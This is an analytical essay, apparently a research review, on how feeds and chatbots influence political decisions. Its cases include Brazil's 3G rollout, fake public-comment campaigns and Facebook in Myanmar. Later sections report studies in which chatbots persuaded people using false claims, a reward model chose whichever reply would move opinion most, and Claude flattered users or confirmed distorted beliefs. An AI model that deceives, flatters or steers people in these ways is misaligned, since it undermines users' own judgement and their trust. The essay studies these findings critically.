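The parties' complaints deserve to be taken seriously. Their staff watched the reach of their posts every day and would have noticed a sudden change. Facebook's employees recorded the complaints for colleagues rather than for the press, and had no obvious motive to make the company look worse. But a party that has decided to run a nastier campaign has a motive to blame Facebook for it, and parties that noticed no change had less reason to complain. Party staff also can't know how they would have campaigned without the change. Populist rivals were gaining votes in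 much of Europe at the time, which could have made established parties more negative however Facebook ranked posts.

Such testimony can show that people adapted to what they believed the algorithm rewarded, but not how many parties did so or how much of the change the algorithm caused. Their belief may also not hold everywhere, since Piccardi and colleagues found on X in 2024 that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

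Researchers could check the Polish estimate by counting negative posts before and after the change. To identify the cause, they could compare parties that relied heavily on Facebook before 2018 with parties that did not, looking at leaflets and manifestos as well as posts. If the heavily reliant parties became more negative only on Facebook, the effect was real but limited to their posts. If their manifestos also shifted more than other parties' did, that would make the claim about policy positions much more credible. Manifestos would still only show what parties promise, while the fourth link concerns what they do in office.

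### Facebook and public money in Brazil

Each deputy in Brazil's lower house can propose amendments to the federal budget that send funds to particular municipalities, often for roads, schools or clinics. From 2011 to 2014, each deputy's amendments were capped at between $4.2 million and $4.7 million, so sending more to one town left less for others. *Social Media and the Behavior of Politicians* (Bessone, Campante and colleagues, 2022) examines how these transfers changed as Facebook spread.

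Facebook grew from about 4 million Brazilian users in 2009 to 92 million in 2014, and most of them used it on phones. Bessone and colleagues had no figures for Facebook use in each municipality, so they used the arrival of 3G mobile internet as a proxy. Coverage rose from 30% of municipalities to 67% between 2011 and 2014. The telecoms regulator set deadlines according to population, and phone companies took turns choosing places from its list, so deputies had little chance to bring 3G to their own strongholds first. The researchers compared municipalities that gained 3G in these years with those that still lacked it at the end.

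The researchers collected all 460,540 posts from deputies' public Facebook pages and used software to identify the municipalities mentioned in posts and in speeches to Congress. Once a municipality had 3G, deputies' posts mentioned it 15.7% more often than expected from the trend in unconnected places. Those posts also drew more likes, shares and comments. Mentions in speeches fell by 4%. The estimate for transfers was a fall of 15%, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

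These averages include many deputies who had hardly any voters in the municipality and no reason to court it. Fortunately for the researchers, each Brazilian state elects several deputies, who can all win votes anywhere in the state. Bessone and colleagues could therefore compare how different deputies treated the same town in the same year, depending on how much each relied on it:

deputy's activity towards a town = γ × (3G coverage × town's share of the deputy's votes) + a constant for the deputy and town as a pair + a constant for the town that year + a constant for the deputy that year

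The constants absorb a deputy's long-standing ties to a town, anything that affects all deputies' interest in the town (such as a growing population), and anything that changes one deputy's behaviour everywhere (such as an approaching election). γ then measures whether 3G changed deputies' behaviour more in the towns they relied on.

When a municipality's share of a deputy's votes was one standard deviation (2.33 percentage points) above average, the deputy mentioned it in 69% more Facebook posts if it had 3G than if it did not. But the deputy was also 30% less likely to mention it in a speech in a given year and 70% less likely to send it any transfer. The fall in transfers came from the tenth of municipalities most important to a deputy. Within that group, money moved from strongholds with 3G to those without it.

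The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimated fall in the amount of money was 5.6% and not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a 70% fall in the chance of receiving any. Most towns get nothing from most deputies, and the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine transformation, which can handle zeros but makes percentages depend on the unit of currency. Going from nothing to 100,000 Brazilian reais is an increase of 12.2 on the transformed scale if the unit is one real, but 5.3 if the unit is a thousand reais.

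Bessone and colleagues explain the shift with a model of electoral competition. Facebook posts mainly reach people who have chosen to follow a politician, while a new clinic benefits everyone in town and can win over undecided voters. For example, a deputy might have to choose which of two equally important towns gets a clinic. Each town has 400 undecided voters, and a clinic would win over a quarter of them. If Facebook then arrives in one town and half of its undecided voters become more firmly attached to one politician or another, a clinic there would win only 50 votes. The deputy therefore builds it in the other town, where it would win 100.

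Two other findings fit this explanation. Deputies with relatively unsafe seats increased their Facebook activity as much as the others, but did not cut speeches or transfers to connected strongholds. Deputies also lost votes at the 2014 election in strongholds that had gained 3G, relative to those that had not, as we would expect if deputies had neglected the connected strongholds.

Connected towns became more visible to deputies and reacted more to their posts, but they received less money, the opposite of what a simple version of the weak-control thesis predicts. The study also doesn't fit a simple institutional account, on which platforms only transmit what people and institutions would have done anyway. The budget rules and the electoral system stayed the same, yet the arrival of a new technology moved money between towns. Deputies, rather than anyone at Facebook, chose which town should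 get a clinic, and how safe their seats were determined whether they moved the money. A convincing account needs both the technology and the deputies' incentives.

The study is also weaker evidence about feeds than its subject suggests because, like other research on mobile internet, it examined differences in access, not in ranking. A Wilson Center essay (2024) argues that engagement ranking made social media more polarizing in Brazil and elsewhere, but the 3G study does not test this. The researchers also did not measure what residents wanted. A smaller transfer is evidence that a deputy made less effort for a town, which is only an indirect sign of lower responsiveness. Because the budget was capped, the unconnected towns gained what the connected ones lost.

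### Letters from constituents who do not exist

Officials also judge public opinion from letters and emails, which no feed ranks. If AI can write convincing letters in any quantity, whoever runs the AI can make an opinion look common without persuading anyone to hold it. This would affect the second link directly.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from human ones, and described the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these letters as examples for GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, to write its own. They sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and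 some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

Legislators answered the AI-written emails almost as often as human-written ones, with an overall difference of 2%. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health care, and slightly higher for the AI-written emails on education, though not significantly. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI-written emails did worse, but only by about 4%. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as an email from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

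Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible and worth its time. Replies are a reasonable measure of whether AI text passes for human text but a poor measure of influence, because an office can politely answer a letter that changes nobody's mind. The students' letters did not come from real constituents either, so the experiment could not compare how legislators treat genuine and fabricated opinion. The researchers did not ask for a particular vote or record any votes.

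The second link could break if officials learn to distrust the letters they receive. An official who suspects that half her letters are fake may discount all of them, including those from people who wrote their own. Citizens would then lose influence, but neither the software nor its users would gain any. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) studies how awareness that letters may be AI-written affects political attitudes and behaviour.

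### Mass comments and the people who pay for them

American agencies usually invite public comments before they change a rule. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of them fake, according to a New York Attorney General's investigation reported by the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021).

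The broadband industry paid for almost half of the fake comments. It ran a $4.2 million campaign through Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, according to Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021). The campaign hired firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms invented people's responses instead. It produced 8.5 million fake comments for about 50 cents each. On the other side, one college student used an automated script to generate some seven million comments in favour of net neutrality. None of this required a language model. Only 6% of the comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot, as Brookings notes.

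The FCC repealed the rule, but it had proposed to do so before the comments arrived. The investigators found that many of the industry's comments provided "cover" for the repeal. If so, the campaign, though fraudulent and expensive, helped officials defend the decision but did not cause it.

A recent case in California is a more plausible example of a changed decision. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. It received more than 20,000 emails against the plan, although its proposals typically attract only a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) revealed that the emails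 came through CiviClick, a company that called itself an AI-powered advocacy platform.

It is not certain that AI wrote any of the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI tools in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the air district had suspicions but had reached no definite conclusion. It is also unclear how many emails were fake. The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on them, and of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the message sent in their name. Even if those five were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the fake share would run from about 15% to 95%.

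Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". He earns his living from such campaigns, so his testimony deserves at least as much caution as the European parties'. The vote was seven to five, so the emails needed to sway only two members to decide the result. But the board faced several other pressures, listed in GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, so nobody can say how it would have voted without the emails. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and an appeals court had struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost.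 One member who voted no gave cost as her reason.

Klink has not disclosed who paid for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. That connection is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the gas company paid.

The funding is clearer in a San Francisco Bay Area dispute, but the outcome is less settled. Ten residents denied sending emails submitted in their names against clean air rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group behind the campaign received $150,000 from the oil company. The group claimed victory after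 regulators recommended delaying the rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The recommendation is not yet a final decision, and regulators may have had other reasons for it.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned from the supposed senders that they hadn't written them. This is good evidence for the second link, since the commissioners believed the emails expressed constituents' real opinions, at least until they checked. California's legislature is now considering a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments.

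In all these campaigns, people with an interest in the outcome decided what officials should see and paid for or wrote software to produce it. The campaigns support the institutional account more than the weak-control thesis, because the software had no target of its own and no ranking algorithm was involved. They also show that a false picture of public opinion can mislead officials, and a feed could create such a picture even if nobody paid for it.

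### A test of the missing link

The evidence is weakest for the fourth link. No study described here changed a ranking algorithm and then checked whether a government decided differently. The 3G study measured decisions without measuring ranking, the European parties described only ranking, and the comment campaigns did not go through feeds.

Such a study would have to change the feeds of whole towns, because officials respond to what their constituents post as well as to what they see in their own feeds. A platform could rank local political posts by engagement in a randomly chosen group of towns and, in the other towns, by a rule that makes the feed more representative of residents' opinions. Researchers would poll residents in both groups, ask officials to estimate the results, and record what the officials said and how they voted and spent money over the following year or two.

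The polls are essential because they would show whether ranking by engagement changed residents' opinions as well as councils' decisions. If it changed both, the councils might simply be responding to citizens whose minds the feed had changed. If it changed only the decisions, officials would be responding to what the feed made visible. The researchers could then find out why by giving a random half of the officials in each group accurate polls of their own residents. If officials had misread public opinion, these polls should remove most of the effect. If the effect persisted, officials probably knew what the majority wanted and were responding to the most vocal people instead.

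The experiment would need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on councils' decisions, it would need

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 municipalities in each group

Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, enough for this comparison. But even a study that used all of them to test whether polls remove the effect could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations or more. Feeds also cross municipal borders, so the researchers might have to assign whole regions, which would reduce the number of independent units and make the estimates less precise. A platform that ran the experiment would also be altering the politics of thousands of towns to test its own influence, and residents and their councils might reasonably refuse to allow that.

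## The same tests applied to chatbots

A feed selects from posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its own answers. It talks with one person at a time, in conversations that no rival or journalist can see. People also bring it questions, often about what they should do. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is inviting an opinion in a way that someone opening Instagram is not.

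These differences could make a chatbot better than a feed at steering people. A chatbot can produce an argument for almost any position, and many people use one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025.

### Persuasion in paid studies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for one stance from a politically balanced list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They needed to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven, over nine minutes.

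Talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points (52%) further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which implies shifts of about 10.5 and 6.9 points. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points, which counts against the popular fear that AI will persuade people by knowing their weaknesses.

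The models that persuaded best made the most factual claims, but a larger share of those claims tended to be false. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows what happened when the training or the instructions changed. A reward model here is a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will persuade best.

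| Change | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to two open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The same models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| A model told to use invented facts | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the persuasion does not seem to come from lying. False claims look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. The third row shows that accuracy can rise without a loss of persuasiveness. But a company or campaign that measured only persuasion would have no reason to check for errors.

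In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' choice of candidate, with experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots had more effect on people who at first opposed the candidate, and that factual arguments worked better than talk about personality. Some of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in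 what the models "know" and so spread inaccuracies unevenly.

A four-point effect on a candidate's rating does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides, because most people whose rating of her rises from 20 to 24 will still vote against her.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to change minds, so a chatbot's effect also depends on whether it persuades better than they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared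 with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
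| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally replied within a second in 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

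AI therefore did better in these experiments mostly because it wrote more, and this advantage may not carry over to a doorstep or a courtroom, where people can talk faster than they type. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than a world champion.

Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, so a further experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Participants were giving up real money, but donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than casting a vote or taking out a mortgage.

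### Why ordinary use is different

Participants in these experiments were paid to give the chatbot their attention. Outside a study, people have to start a political conversation and stay in it, and many would rather do something else. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and compares the costs of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. It concludes that chatbots do not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion, mainly because it is hard to get voters to talk to them. It predicts that the risk will grow as more people use chatbots for their own reasons.

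The researchers also gave the chatbot its goal. In ordinary use, someone who asks about a tax normally gets an answer from a model that has no instructions to defend or attack it. The answer may still lean one way, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots shifted political views without instructions to persuade. But their own experiments measured an effect of about 13 points for AI that had a persuasive goal, which is weak evidence of its effect without such instructions.

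The experiments also had nobody arguing the other side. In an election, the other side has chatbots too, and warns voters against its opponents' tools. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data favoured the other party. Such a warning protects people from a biased chatbot, but it can also make them keep a mistaken belief despite a good argument against it.

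Finally, most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people, most of them about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

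If the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so it seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and instructions. If opinions on these questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the immediate effect is 0.43 standard deviations, over three times the effect of switching on X's ranked feed for seven weeks, and the effect after ten months is 0.06. A single conversation with a chatbot therefore appears to change opinions much more than a feed does at first, but the lasting change appears to be as small as those in many feed experiments. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is unknown, and for people who consult a chatbot every day, that matters more than the effect of any one conversation.

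### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

Experiments cannot show how often people choose to hand decisions to a chatbot. To study this, Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation could distort a person's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It could replace a person's moral judgement with the chatbot's, as when a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict. Or it could lead people to hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to a lover.

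A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three scales. It also rated four conditions that might make people easier to influence, including emotional attachment to the chatbot and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, it looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. The software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group so the researchers did not have to read users' messages.

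Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted inconsistently with their values appeared in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

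At 100 million conversations a day, a round number Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, even a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. In one group of cases, people sent romantic partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but classification errors could also make the figures too high. If the software wrongly found a harmful action in one of every 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.02%, about the same as the reported rate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Claude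 was also used to judge Claude's own conversations, and a model may miss the kind of flattery it tends to produce.

The data come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, listed Anthropic as their affiliation. The company has an interest in reporting that serious harm is rare. But the paper contains findings that a company would not choose to advertise, and Raymond Douglas, another of its authors, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team published its classification instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

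In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only where people showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

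These approval ratings matter because companies have used people's preferences to train chatbots. A chatbot trained to win approval could learn to flatter, just as Russell fears a recommender learns to win clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this process, a model that Anthropic trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

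### How far the evidence reaches

The five claims set out earlier for feeds, from exposure to resistance to correction, apply to chatbots as follows.

| Claim | Evidence for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Certain for anyone who asks, because the software writes the answer |
| Influence | Strong in paid experiments; in ordinary use, mostly people's own accounts and signs in their conversations |
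| Steering | Researchers moved opinion towards stances they had chosen; nobody has shown that ordinary answers move the public in one direction |
| Control towards a target | Parts of the necessary loop worked in an experiment; nobody has tested whether it corrects a disturbance |
| Resistance to correction | None of these studies tested it |

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which way to push opinion, towards the left on some issues and towards the right on others, and opinion moved that way. Switching a feed on or off doesn't let researchers choose the direction. The results are good evidence that a chatbot can move opinion in a direction someone chooses.

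The conversations with Claude are weaker evidence of influence because they have no comparison group. A man who sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote might otherwise have sent a worse one, or asked a friend to write it. The conversations also do not look much like political steering. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and such flattery would push conservatives and socialists in opposite directions.

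The reward model in the 2025 experiments comes closest to controlling opinion, which a feed's software does not measure. Before each reply, it used the conversation so far to predict how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's opinion, then selected the one with the largest predicted change. Each answer gave it new information about how far the participant's opinion still was from the target. The researchers chose that target, and the gain was modest, at 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. But a campaign could build the same loop, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that it made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

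### The same advice to millions of people

A chatbot might steer a society even if it persuades each person only slightly, because so many people consult it. Human advisers have biases too, but these partly cancel out when people consult different advisers.

Suppose a million people each ask for advice on a choice between A and B, and an adviser's bias typically changes a client's chance of choosing A by 2 percentage points, up or down. The typical effect on the whole million is

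2 × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n) percentage points

where n is the number of advisers, each with the same number of clients, and r is the correlation between their biases. The table compares three cases.

| Advisers | Typical effect on the whole group | People who choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people with independent biases | 0.02 points | 200 |
| 10,000 people whose biases have a correlation of 0.25 | 1 point | 10,000 |
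| One chatbot | 2 points | 20,000 |

Each client is equally easy to influence in all three cases. A single chatbot has a hundred times the collective effect of independent advisers, but only twice the effect of advisers who share some of their biases. The comparison with advisers who share biases is more realistic, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and financial advisers read the same newspapers. How much chatbots add to the collective effect therefore depends on how uniform advice already was, and on whether they replace human advisers or only a search engine.

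This kind of collective influence does not require advice tailored to each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which fits the small benefit of personal information in the British experiments. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would therefore lose little influence. Competition between companies would help only if their models leaned in different directions, and on personal matters they apparently do not. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison in which several models all gave more sycophantic advice than members of the public did.

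The most plausible way that chatbots now steer people may be their shared habit of telling people what they want to hear. A test of this could measure, for example, how often people apologize after a quarrel, rather than their support for a party. *Tailored to you* reviews research which found that sycophantic advice can change how people feel about their relationships, and that people report following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But in another experiment the paper cites, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons.

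None of this shows that uniform advice has changed what a population does. To show that, researchers would first have to ask the main chatbots the same questions many times, phrased as different kinds of users would phrase them, and measure how uniform the answers are. They would then need to know what people did afterwards, which they can rarely learn from the conversations.

The best test would use a new version of a model. If an audit showed that the new version recommended A more often, the company could give it to a random part of its users a few months before the rest, and ask users in both groups who had agreed to take part what they eventually chose. If about half the users would choose A anyway, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points requires

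2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800 people in each group

That is a tiny sample for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Detecting a difference of half a point would take 16 times as many people, and the service would still have more than enough. The comparison would again miss spillovers between friends. To measure those, the company would also need to introduce the new version in some cities or regions before others, because no comparison group remains once everyone has it.

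## Separating the algorithm from its owners, its users and the institutions around it

If a company ran that experiment and found that its new chatbot had changed what people decided, it would still not know whom to hold responsible. The software gave the advice, employees trained it, and users asked for it and followed it. On the interventionist account of causation, all of these can be causes of the same decision, so showing that humans caused it does not rule out the algorithm as a cause. Identifying the causes requires asking how the decision would differ if one of these factors changed and the rest stayed the same.

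### A procedure for assigning causes

Two comparisons are especially useful for a feed. The first changes the owner but keeps the objective, meaning what the ranking algorithm maximizes. The second changes the objective but keeps the owner. In the invented example below, the outcome is the share of hostile posts in an average feed.

| Objective | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 12% | 11% |
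| Users' ratings of posts | 6% | 5% |

Changing only the owner lowers the share by 1 point, and changing only the objective lowers it by 6. If A ranks by engagement and sells to B, who switches to ratings, the share falls from 12% to 5%. Anyone who compared the feed before and after the sale would correctly credit B with the whole 7-point drop, since B chose the new objective, but that would be a poor guide to policy. A law that made A rank by ratings would lower the share by 6 points without a sale, while a forced sale to a buyer who kept the old objective would lower it by only 1.

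Real sales seldom allow such a clean comparison, because new owners also replace staff, rewrite the rules and drive some users away.

Causes can also depend on one another. Suppose a false rumour brings 100 people to a riot. If nobody had written it, none would have come, and if the feed had not promoted it, only 20 would have. Removing the author prevents 100% of the attendance and removing the promotion prevents 80%, which adds up to 180%. It is therefore a mistake to treat the effects of the author and the algorithm as shares that must add up to 100%.

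To judge how responsible each person or organization is, we also need to know whether they could have changed the outcome, whether they knew it was likely, and what they did about it. A user who believes a rumour and shares it helps to cause the riot, but she is less to blame than an executive who read a warning and ignored it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, assign causes differently. They argue that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on the systems' effects on society, which nobody can fully predict or trace to a single person, and do not claim that the systems are conscious. But prices affect society in the same way, and an outcome that no single person caused may still have been caused by a small group. The procedure offers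 a stricter test. There would be good reason to call a system an actor if an outcome stayed the same whoever owned the system and whatever objective they gave it. If the outcome changes with the objective, whoever sets the objective still has power over it.

### Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. They killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Harari presents Facebook's part in this as an example of algorithms acting by themselves. With the evidence in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), we can separate three causes: the military's propaganda, Facebook's failure to remove hateful posts, and its ranking.

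The propaganda is the best documented of these. A New York Times investigation in 2018 found that hundreds of military personnel had set up fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then filled them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people were online. The campaign went back about five years. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Myanmar, found that the military and a Buddhist nationalist movement called Ma Ba Tha together employed hundreds of people to work full-time on such propaganda. By the end of 2017, the official page of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had more than 1.3 million followers, who could have seen his posts even in a chronological feed.

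The military also planned and carried out the attacks, in a country that had long persecuted the Rohingya. This campaign would not have happened without the military, though it might have happened without Facebook.

Facebook's second contribution was employing too few Burmese-speaking moderators. In mid-2014, its employees admitted to local activists that only one, based in Dublin, was covering Myanmar. By April 2018, according to a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, there were five for 18 million users. Facebook told Rio in June 2017 that it reviewed reported posts within six hours on average. She and her colleagues checked and found that most reports took more than 48 hours to get a response, if they got one at all. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported a post that had provoked calls to kill a human rights defender, and Facebook replied four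 times that the post broke no rules. A different feed algorithm would not have fixed this, because the company was failing to remove posts that people had reported.

The evidence on ranking is more indirect. Amnesty International argues that Facebook's software actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya because inflammatory posts held people's attention. Much of its evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. In 2016, the company's researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In 2019, an employee wrote of compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook. These are serious admissions by people who had seen the data, but they concern the company's systems in general, not Myanmar in 2017. The best-known change to Facebook's ranking, which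 favoured comments and reshares, came in 2018, so it cannot have contributed to the 2017 attacks.

The most revealing evidence on ranking in Myanmar is an anecdote. In July 2014, a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl, and deadly riots followed in Mandalay. Facebook then helped a local peace campaign by releasing stickers that users could attach to hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". According to an activist who promoted the stickers, the software counted them as a sign that people enjoyed a post, and showed it more widely. If the activist was right, neither Facebook's staff nor the military wanted this result. On this account, users had changed their behaviour for the better, but their stickers spread the hateful posts further because the software's objective did not distinguish protest from approval.

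Investigators have differed in how strongly they link Facebook to the violence. The UN mission called the link between hate speech, online and offline, and real-world violence "more than circumstantial", but asked for an independent and thorough study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. It also complained that the company had not supplied adequate data. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Facebook commissioned, wrote in 2018 that posts had been linked to violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood". Amnesty International went furthest, concluding that the company, now called Meta, had substantially contributed to the harm.

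None of these investigations compared what people in Myanmar saw with what they would have seen under another ordering rule, or estimated how much less violence there would have been without ranking. The timing of posts is also inconclusive. Interactions in one Facebook group rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017, just as the military operations began, but Rohingya militants attacked government forces on those same days, which could explain both the surge and the operations.

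Amnesty International also cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, which found that killings were 65–77% higher in villages that received the signal of a radio station broadcasting hatred. This is good evidence that propaganda can increase violence. But the station's staff chose every word and every listener heard the same programme, so if anything, the study shows that a mass medium can do this without a ranking algorithm.

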